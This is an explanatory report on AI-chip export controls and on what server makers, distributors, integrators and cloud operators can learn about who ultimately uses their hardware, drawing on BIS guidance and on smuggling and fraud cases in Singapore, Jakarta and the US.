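# Can resellers of AI hardware verify who runs powerful models on it?

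## Who sells AI hardware, and what each seller can see

Large AI models run on specialised processors called graphics processing units (GPUs), or AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and contract manufacturers, mostly in Asia, make them. Other companies build the chips into servers, ship them, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. A reseller, in the broad sense, is any company between the chip designer and the end user (whoever finally uses the hardware), whether it sells machines or only rents out their computing power.

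Governments care about resellers mainly because of export controls. According to Nvidia's 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), the US government began requiring licences to send Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to many more countries, and to buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. The rules are meant to prevent diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, expects sellers to look into suspicious orders, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

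The question of who runs powerful models on AI hardware combines four questions: who the user is, where the machine is, who controls it (that is, who holds the administrator's passwords and decides who may log in), and what runs on it. How much a seller can learn by looking depends on which one it is asking, and answering one often leaves the other three open. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a fund that buys AI servers to lease them out. The fund's manager lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. An inspector there could have confirmed that every server was at the location listed in the paperwork without learning which ones customers in China were using.

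### One order, from California to Jakarta

A larger deal shows the whole supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal investigation, describes 32 server racks with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 in all. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold the racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025. Indosat rents them to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

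Lawyers told the Journal that all of this was legal. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. (The rules have tightened since. In November 2026 BIS issued new ones that require a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports.)

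The chip designer Nvidia knows who its direct customers are, where to send the bill and the goods, and the serial numbers of the chips it ships. These customers are mostly server makers, distributors and integrators. Nvidia has less information about its "indirect customers", such as cloud companies, ordinary businesses and public bodies. It estimates its revenue from them using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and warns investors that the true figures may differ. Nvidia estimated that a single indirect customer accounted for at least a tenth of its revenue in fiscal 2025, or at least $13 billion.

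Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave much the same account at a Senate hearing in December 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), he said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers.

The chip designer can know something about buyers beyond the first sale. Nvidia's engineers help cloud companies and large businesses plan their systems, often alongside the integrator installing them, so Nvidia has a fair idea of who the customer is on big projects. Nvidia also said of the Jakarta deal that its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments. But *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia had to phone customers and send out field inspectors to learn whether their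 businesses were genuine. It would have less need to do that if it had good records of its customers' customers.

The next seller is the server maker, which was Aivres in this case but is more often a company such as Dell, Supermicro or Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It learns the same things about its buyer that Nvidia learned about the server maker. Since its workers install the chips, it can also record which chip serial numbers went into which server. This record is useful because someone with a screwdriver can later move chips to another chassis in an afternoon. Racks like the ones in Jakarta need liquid cooling and a great deal of power, so someone on the selling side also has to know a fair amount about the building that will house them.

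After delivery, the server maker mostly hears from a machine's owner when something breaks. A warranty claim or spare-part request comes with a serial number and a return address, which are a decent clue to where the server has gone. But someone who has diverted a server has good reason to buy parts elsewhere, so the maker can't tell from a customer's silence whether the server was diverted or is just working.

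The Jakarta deal suggests that a server maker can know who will use its hardware as well as who buys it. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres first found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks only once it had that contract. So the server maker knew the tenant (the customer who rents the computing power) before it sold the hardware. At least some of the time, then, a seller that doesn't know the eventual user never had a commercial reason to ask.

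The big server makers sell to data centre operators both directly and through other companies, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A distributor buys stock and sells it on to smaller dealers. It knows the next buyer's name and delivery address, which may well be a warehouse or a freight company, and it may never open the crate. Outsiders who have only the paperwork can struggle to tell what a crate contains. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, gave only an assessment that the servers at the centre of a fraud inquiry "may contain Nvidia chips".

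An integrator, the company that assembles, installs and configures the servers on site, sees far more, but only briefly. Its staff connect the network and often set the first passwords, so on installation day the integrator knows better than anyone else in the chain where the machine is and who is taking control of it. The customer then changes the passwords, and the technicians don't come back unless there is a maintenance contract. One American integrator, International Computer Concepts, told Martin that its Malaysian customers had passed screening, background checks and know-your-customer checks, the inquiries into identity and ownership that banks make. These checks are useful, but they are done before the sale, and the servers will be in use for years after it.

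A cloud operator, a company that rents out computing power over the internet, keeps the machines, so Indosat knows where its racks are. It can also keep track of the name on a tenant's account, how the tenant pays, the network addresses it connects from, how many chips it uses and for how many hours, and how much data goes in and out. The operator can't easily see what the tenant is computing, because tenants encrypt their traffic and contracts usually forbid snooping. A tenant that rents whole servers also often installs its own operating system, which leaves the operator able to observe only power consumption and traffic volumes.

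A cloud reseller rents computing power from an operator and rents it out under its own brand, so the operator's records list the reseller as the customer instead of the end user. The reseller knows who its users are but has no machine to inspect. Neither company can identify both the user and the machine's location from its own records, and nothing in the ordinary course of business requires them to compare records.

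The name on a contract may not identify the user. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the Journal heard that university representatives took part in the negotiations with Indosat, though only INF Tech signed. Indosat's chief executive said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether people at Fudan log in.

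Nvidia is now trying to regain some of the visibility it loses after the first sale of its chips. It will require cloud operators outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports the location and identity of chips. The tool currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, roughly the number that a single leading AI company may put into one data centre. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and denied having believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, was diverting chips to China.

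### Bills go one way and machines another

A seller's invoices don't always show which country its hardware goes to. In its accounts for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue, or about 18%, to Singapore because it sorted sales by the customer's billing address. According to a footnote, customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" and the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of hardware went to some country other than the one on the bill.

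The gap had also been widening. Nvidia's billings to Singapore grew about tenfold in two years, from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023, while its total revenue grew a little under fivefold.

Billing through Singapore is not by itself evidence of smuggling. Multinational companies run their invoices through a single regional office for tax and accounting reasons, so a server billed to Singapore may be lawfully installed in Ohio. But a diverted server would have the same sort of bill.

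A year later, Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address. The new breakdown, in the *Segment Information* note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, no longer has a line for Singapore. Customers in China (including Hong Kong) accounted for $17.1 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue by billing address and $25.0 billion by headquarters, so Nvidia must have billed at least $7.9 billion of sales to Chinese-headquartered companies at addresses outside China. Headquarters are a better guide than billing addresses to who the customer is, but they don't show where the hardware is. Nvidia warns that, under both measures, the end customer and the shipping location may be different.

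### Why running a model is harder to notice than training one

How much hardware someone needs matters as well as who has it. Training a model (creating it) and running it (using it afterward) require very different amounts.

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, and all of them normally have to sit in the chips' fast memory while the model works. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. That makes one trillion bytes, or about 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight such chips:

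8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

So the model fits into one server, with 128 GB to spare. The fit is tight because the spare memory has to hold all the data the model stores for its current conversations.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters, which anyone may download. To run the version that stores each parameter in one byte, with long inputs, Moonshot recommended at least sixteen H200s, or two servers. For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the company stored most parameters in half a byte each. The download shrank to about 600 GB, and Moonshot's recommended minimum fell to a single eight-chip server. At half a byte each, even two trillion parameters would take up only 1,000 GB.

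Training is another matter. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster in Memphis with more than 100,000 chips. Meta put its training run at about 31 million chip-hours. One eight-chip server, if the job could fit on it at all, would need around 440 years. The frugal end of the range is still large: the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2,048 chips for its V3 model. (The Jakarta order, at 2,304 newer chips, is bigger than that.)

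Anyone who wants to train a leading model has to gather thousands of chips, link them with very fast networking and keep them busy for weeks or months. Several sellers will notice an order like that, and training also leaves signs in the data centre. Someone who only wants to run a model can buy one server. Eight chips cost about $350,000 at the Jakarta price of roughly $43,000 per chip, and plenty of hospitals, banks and universities place orders of that size for ordinary reasons. Ten servers in ten cities, under ten company names, can run ten copies of the same model as well as ten servers in one room.

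One server can answer only so many users at a time, so a company with a popular chatbot, or a government that wants thousands of AI agents working around the clock, needs many servers. To a seller, running a model at that scale starts to look a lot like training one, because both involve large orders and heavy electricity use. A user who needs only a few copies of the model is still hard to spot.

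A frontier-capable deployment, meaning a set of chips large enough to train or run models near the best available, can be anything from a building with 100,000 chips to a single rack holding an eight-chip server. A reseller that scrutinises only its largest orders has a decent chance of noticing the building, but would ship the server without checking the order.

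## What the law requires a seller to know about its customer

Under US law, most of what a seller of AI servers must do depends on what it knows when it ships them. It doesn't have to be certain who will use them. But the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), define knowledge broadly, so a seller can "know" something in the legal sense even if nobody told it.

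### What counts as knowing

Knowledge includes both being sure of a fact and having "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will become true, according to the definition quoted in a GW Thompson Law article about an export case. A post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, calls the high-probability test an equal alternative to actual knowledge. BIS can infer such awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning more.

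Suppose a buyer in Dublin orders fifty servers and asks whether the warranty covers repairs in Shenzhen. There may be an innocent explanation, but a server maker that ships the servers without asking anything further will have trouble persuading BIS that it didn't know they were going to China.

In a case GW Thompson Law discusses, BIS needed even less to conclude that a seller had knowledge of a violation. Another company had warned a firm called Unisol that its sale of certain cameras was illegal, and BIS based its conclusion on that warning. In its charging letter, BIS didn't address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning.

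BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" in the definition of "knowledge" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. In return, it offered a safe harbour that would protect sellers who followed set steps. The definition still refers to a high probability, so sellers don't face the stricter test, but they also have no list of steps that would ensure they are protected.

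Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes with the export regulations, a seller should first look for red flags, meaning facts about a transaction that oblige it to inquire further. If there are none, the seller can take the customer's word and has no duty to "go behind" it. If there is one, the seller must ask about the use, the user and the country of destination, then reassess all the information. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale, or submit the facts to BIS (usually as a licence application) and wait.

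A company can't avoid this by deliberately staying ignorant. BIS calls that "self-blinding", and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will go. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. It can also treat what one employee knows as known to the whole company. If a salesperson in Singapore hears that an order is really for a firm in Shanghai, the head office in California may be legally considered to know it too.

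The law tests the seller's conduct and doesn't require a guarantee of the end use. BIS says that it wants industry to help prevent illegal exports "while minimizing the regulatory burden on exporters". A guarantee would make a distributor responsible for what its customer's customer does three years later, and most distributors have no records of that. The drawback of the milder standard is that a careful seller can comply even if a buyer lies convincingly and the servers end up running in Shenzhen.

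Some licence requirements depend only on what the goods are and where, or to whom, they are going, regardless of what the seller knows. BIS can impose a civil penalty for breaking one of these even if the seller made an honest mistake. A federal appeals court upheld this power in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

### Who answers for a resale

American export rules still apply to the goods after they leave the United States. The EAR call a shipment from one foreign country to another a reexport, and a change of end use or end user within one foreign country an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence, which the company making the move has to get. If a distributor in Thailand sells American servers on to Shanghai, for example, the distributor has to apply for the licence.

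The server maker that supplied the distributor is also liable if it knew of the plan when it shipped. If it had no reason to suspect anything, the original sale remains lawful. But once it finds out, it is bound by General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to deal in goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. A server maker that learns in March where its January shipment went can't sell spare parts for those machines or send an engineer to fix them. According to Hughes Hubbard (2025), a law firm's note, BIS also applies the prohibition to financing and even to mere use of the goods.

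BIS advises sellers to get a signed promise that the customer will follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. The promise is useful because a buyer's refusal to sign is a red flag. But the distributor signs it, and the next buyer may never have seen it.

### The papers of 13 May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS published three documents on AI chips, one of which concerned chips made in China. BIS argued that these chips probably depend on American technology in their design or production. It saw "a high probability" that somebody had needed a licence and that General Prohibition 10 therefore applied. According to Hughes Hubbard, a cloud operator trying to comply would have to stop using such chips unless the supplier confirmed that it had BIS's authorisation or the operator obtained its own.

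In a second document, a policy statement on training, BIS warned that a seller may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud operator if the seller knows the operator will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. (From here on, "China" means this whole group.) An operator that already owns the chips may also need a licence if it starts using them for such training, as may Americans who support that training.

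The licence requirement in the warning applies only when there is also knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Aivres knew that INF Tech would rent the Jakarta racks, but a finance and health startup renting them wouldn't by itself have triggered the requirement. The warning also covers only training, so it doesn't apply to a company that rents chips to run a finished model. BIS can still put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even when the company has broken no rule.

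The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven new red flags, seven due diligence actions for vetting new customers and cloud operators, and the details to collect in an end-user statement, which is a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where, and for what. The guidance isn't binding in itself, and BIS says its suggestions on paperwork aren't meant to replace checks that already work.

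Even so, the guidance changes what a prudent seller does. Under the older procedure, a seller that had received no suspicious information could proceed. Several of the new red flags are gaps in information that a seller will discover only by asking, such as a missing installation address or a cloud operator that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also expects the seller to examine a new customer's ownership and business before anything looks wrong. Hughes Hubbard reads the papers as groundwork for enforcement cases built on "awareness of a high probability", and expects chip suppliers to question foreign data centres more closely to protect themselves.

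### The rule that BIS stopped enforcing

The papers accompanied the Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. BIS had issued that rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that treated countries differently by tier, and it controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The industry and several allied governments objected. The text of the rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement, which caused trouble a year later.

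Since 17 November 2023, a licence had been required for buyers whose ultimate parent is in China, including Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from its old place in the regulations into the new worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, it was unclear whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

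On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on access to the best chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later BIS replied with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said that the license requirement had applied all along, since it predated the Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce the rule covered only what the rule had added.

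Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials spent that week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licences. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came just over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement and less than 17 months after the Diffusion Rule was published.

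BIS has the stronger argument on the text, since its announcement concerned new compliance requirements and the parent-company test was an old one. But a compliance officer reading the regulations in late 2025 would have found the test only in a paragraph that belonged to a rule BIS had publicly abandoned, and BIS acknowledges that companies had been asking about it. The guidance also allows genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already have until further notice. BIS gave sellers no similar assurance and only reminded them how to report their own violations.

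A reseller therefore has to find out who ultimately owns a buyer, even if the buyer's location alone would not make a licence necessary. Chinese-owned buyers outside China seem to be common, judging by how much Nvidia bills to Chinese-headquartered companies at foreign addresses, though some of those sales are of chips that don't need a licence.

BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026 through an interim rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the interim rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A seller also needs a licence, whatever the destination, when it knows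 that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

This second requirement goes much further than the policy statement of May 2025, because it applies even when the seller knows of no military purpose. It also continues to apply after the hardware is exported. A cloud operator that bought chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement also covers American chips that a foreign company builds into its own servers, because the EAR's usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content doesn't apply here.

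### Owners on the Entity List

For years, a company on the Entity List could set up a subsidiary that wasn't on it. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50% or more. BIS suspended the rule that November for one year (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

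If the rule comes back, a seller that knows a foreign customer has even one listed owner will have to find out what percentage that owner holds. If it can't, it will have to apply for any licence that a sale to the owner would require. This duty is unusual because the ordinary procedure only requires a seller to resolve suspicions.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence anyway. It still matters when a buyer has mixed owners. For example, if two listed Chinese companies each hold 30% of a firm in Dublin, their combined 60% would bring the firm under the affiliates rule, but the firm may not have an ultimate parent in China.

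### What sellers must show to send H200s to China

A seller can also apply to BIS for a license to send some advanced chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse such applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. BIS now judges each application for these chips separately, under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

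Most of the conditions in the Federal Register text protect American supply. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and production for China may not use factory capacity that American orders need. Each shipment must also go through independent testing in the United States before export, which can confirm which chips are being shipped but not who will use them.

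Another condition requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. A company in China therefore does the checking, and it has the account records but may have little reason to turn customers away. The American seller can describe the buyer's procedures in its application but will find them hard to test from abroad.

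### Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the EU

Resellers outside the United States must also follow local law, which tends to focus on weapons and listed goods. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for goods on a control list, and for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are meant for weapons of mass destruction. Singapore doesn't commit to enforcing other countries' unilateral controls, but it does prosecute fraud, and a buyer that lies to a server maker about the end user may be committing fraud.

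In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. A company that knows or reasonably suspects that unlisted goods will be misused must give the authorities 30 days' notice. Taiwan requires permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. It also keeps its own list of restricted parties, and added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to it in June 2025.

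The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires a licence for listed goods leaving the EU. For unlisted goods, an exporter that is "aware" of a prohibited military or weapons use must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Most sales between member states need no licence, so a German distributor selling a server to a Polish one need only note on the commercial documents that controls apply if the server leaves the EU.

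"Reasonable grounds to suspect", the phrase used in Singapore and Malaysia, is easier to satisfy than awareness of a high probability. But these laws concern weapons or listed goods, and none has a general test of where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. In practice, a reseller in any of these places that handles Nvidia's chips has to meet the American standard too.

### A customer with no installation address

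Suppose that in December 2026 a trading company in Lisbon orders 40 eight-chip servers from an American server maker. At the Jakarta price, the order comes to about $14 million. The company is a new customer, wants the servers delivered to a freight company's warehouse, and says it hasn't chosen a data centre yet.

Portugal isn't a destination that requires a licence. But BIS treats an unknown installation address as a red flag. It also says that uncertainty about the final owner or user "needs to be resolved" before a sale of advanced computing items, because suppliers of such equipment normally know who they are. So the server maker can't ship yet, and a signed statement that the servers will stay in Europe isn't enough by itself. It has to ask where the machines will run, who will use them and who ultimately owns the buyer. BIS also advises it to get written confirmation from the data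 centre.

| What the server maker learns | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A data centre near Porto confirms that it has space and power ready for the buyer, whose owners and customers are Portuguese | Ship without a licence and keep the records |
| The servers will go on to a data centre in Malaysia | Get a licence first, unless the exception for American-owned users applies |
| The buyer's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen | Get a licence, even if the servers never leave Portugal |
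| The data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Get a licence |
| The buyer is a dealer and can't name its own customer | Wait for a name, or put the facts to BIS |
| The buyer won't answer | Drop the sale, or put the facts to BIS and wait |

It is hard to decide when an answer is good enough. BIS recommends visiting the data centre or using an independent auditor, but it calls this a best practice and sets no minimum. If a server maker receives a letter from Porto and phones the data centre there on a number it found itself, it has probably done what the law requires. If it also gets a reply from a domain registered last week, that is a new red flag and it has to start its checks again.

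The letter may still be a forgery that the phone call fails to expose. If the servers then go to China, the server maker hasn't broken the end-use rules, because it inquired and had no reason to disbelieve the answer. The server maker has less legal protection if the customer lied about its parent company, because the May 2026 guidance describes the licence requirement that depends on the parent company without mentioning what the seller knew.

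## Checking the buyer before the sale

BIS's May 2025 guidance comes down to six checks a seller can make before shipping: screen the names in the deal, trace the buyer's owners, look into the buyer's history, get an end-user statement, get a letter from the data centre, and work out whether the data centre is suited to the order. Someone at a desk can do nearly all of this in a few days. According to *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, BIS could treat a skipped step as deliberate avoidance of facts.

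Take the Lisbon trading company again, which wants 40 eight-chip servers for about $14 million.

### Names and owners

The server maker starts by typing the buyer's name into the Consolidated Screening List, a free search tool in which the US government combines the Entity List with lists kept by the Treasury and the State Department. It should also search for the directors, the freight company and every address on the order. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer's address is the same as or similar to a listed party's, since a company can change its name more easily than its premises. The search takes minutes. Most of the work is clearing false matches by hand, since many people have the same name.

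Screening finds only the names on the list. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells tools for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls and to pay more than $140 million. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million worth of hardware, software and technology to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 over its work on supercomputers. The university kept buying under the name "Central South CAD Center". BIS didn't add that alias to the list until June 2019, so for more than four years screening the English name would have found no match.

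According to the Justice Department, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues in a May 2015 email to use the customer's alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Staff in China hid the customer's connection to the university from the company's export compliance team. A compliance officer who had asked for the customer's registration papers in Chinese, or asked where the equipment would be installed, would have had a fair chance of discovering it.

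Tracing owners takes longer. Singapore's company registry sells a profile of any local company, including its shareholders, for a few dollars, and tracing a simple ownership structure takes an hour or less. But some offshore registries don't publish shareholders, and in November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule giving the general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners. So the server maker may have to ask the Lisbon company for proof of who owns it, or pay an investigator perhaps a few thousand dollars.

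Even a complete company register can mislead a seller. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that, in a Singapore fraud case over AI servers, a court heard that investigators had found a close association between a defendant, Li Ming, his spouse and a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf). A seller who looked up a company with such a shareholder would see a real person's name, correctly entered, and could mistake the nominee for the true owner, without the warning that a gap in the ownership records would give.

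### New companies and empty offices

The guidance gives special weight to October 2022, when BIS first restricted advanced chips bound for China. A customer raises a red flag if it received none of these chips before that month, or if it received some but has taken many more since. BIS also suggests checking whether the company was incorporated after that date, because no one needed a front company to evade the controls before they existed.

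A seller can look up a customer's incorporation date for almost nothing, but by 2026 the date and the customer's order history raise red flags for nearly everyone. Most companies that buy AI servers either placed their first order after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 or have ordered far more since then. The date can help a seller decide whom to question, but it would be foolish to turn customers away because of it.

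Other red flags apply to fewer honest buyers. A customer may have almost no presence online, or an English website that differs in worrying ways from the version in its own language. It may order more chips than one person could use but give only a home address. Its office address may belong to a law firm or a virtual office. The recipient of the servers may be a bank, a mail centre or a freight forwarder, which has no use for them. The Lisbon company raises this last flag, because it wants its order sent to a freight company's warehouse.

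The US government has access to more information than any seller, but it may have missed signs like these. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) found empty offices at Chinese companies that the Trump administration had cleared to receive Nvidia chips (*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their New York Times investigation). Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* puts the number of such companies at two. One of them, New Matrix, which the Commerce Department had approved for H200s, was supposed to be in a recently built industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing.

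*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund that the department had blacklisted in 2024. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a summary of the coverage, reports that the company was 17 months old and that its website showed no employees, vacancies or history. BIS recommends that sellers look at a buyer's age, website, premises and owners.

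An empty office doesn't prove that New Matrix is a front, because Beijing was holding back large-scale H200 imports, as Mills notes, and a company with no chips has little reason to fill an office. But if an official visited before the approval, the visit didn't stop it. Haste may have contributed to the approval. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A seller that holds a licence for such a customer has legal cover, but it may know no more about the customer than it did when it applied.

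### What a signature is worth

The end-user statement that BIS recommends is mostly a form on which the buyer gives its name, address, website and line of business. The buyer also says whether it will use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them (and to whom) or rent out their computing power. It then gives the delivery and installation addresses, and says where its parent company and the end user's parent company are headquartered. A cloud operator also attests that it won't let Chinese companies train models on the chips. The person who signs the statement gives a job title, phone number and email address.

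The buyer does most of the work in a pre-sale check by answering questions. The seller has to compare the answers with each other and with outside records. BIS suggests looking for inconsistencies, such as a phone number from a country other than the supposed end user's.

A signed statement gives the seller claims to check and makes lying riskier for the signer. In Singapore, each count of fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison. If the allegations in the country's largest AI server case are true, the profits can outweigh that risk.

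Singapore prosecutors say that three executives of the Aperia group conspired to deceive Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. The three allegedly told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li Ming allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life, a separate company he controlled, would hold the servers and lease them out.

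Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) puts the total value of the transactions at $390 million. About $250 million of that concerned Wei and his head of sales, and $140 million concerned Li, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Aperia allegedly sold 917 of the servers to two other Singapore companies in 41 transactions instead of keeping them. According to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), early findings in the wider inquiry were that Dell and Supermicro servers had gone to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia.

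The only check that appears in the charges is the buyers' own statement about who would use the servers. The suppliers seem not to have had a letter from a data centre confirming that it would house them. No data centre in Singapore would be expecting servers that were about to leave for Malaysia, so a supplier that insisted on a letter would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. BIS recommended such letters only in May 2025, after Singapore had charged the first three men. The other possible warning sign was the name Luxuriate Your Life, which is odd for a company that leases out AI servers. A name is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask what the company normally does.

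An anonymous tip-off started the Singapore investigation, and the police struggled to establish the facts even with powers that no seller has. They looked into 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). One company they have investigated is Megaspeed, the cloud company that US officials are also investigating. In that inquiry the police could not "rely solely on declarations" made in Singapore and had to seek records from the countries the servers came from and went to, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry complains that Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief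 executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). On 13 November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of one of the two companies that bought from Aperia and chief operating officer of the other. There was no verdict by that date.

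### The Thai buyer missing from its own order

American prosecutors allege a similar lie in a case where the seller did notice something. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a distributor in the US state of Georgia, claimed to represent a Thai company. He ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, and signed certifications that they weren't for China, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. The indictment doesn't name the seller, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* concludes from a model number that it was probably Supermicro, which prosecutors haven't accused of wrongdoing in this case.

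A purchase order for 232 servers, totaling $61,788,560, followed in December. On 26 January 2024 the seller wrote back that it feared the servers would end up in China. The email thread included a company based in China but not the Thai company that was supposedly buying the servers. The company in China, run by Stanley Yi Zheng, supposedly sold fitness electronics. Staff at the chip designer (almost certainly Nvidia) were suspicious too, so the seller put the order on hold and refunded the part payment.

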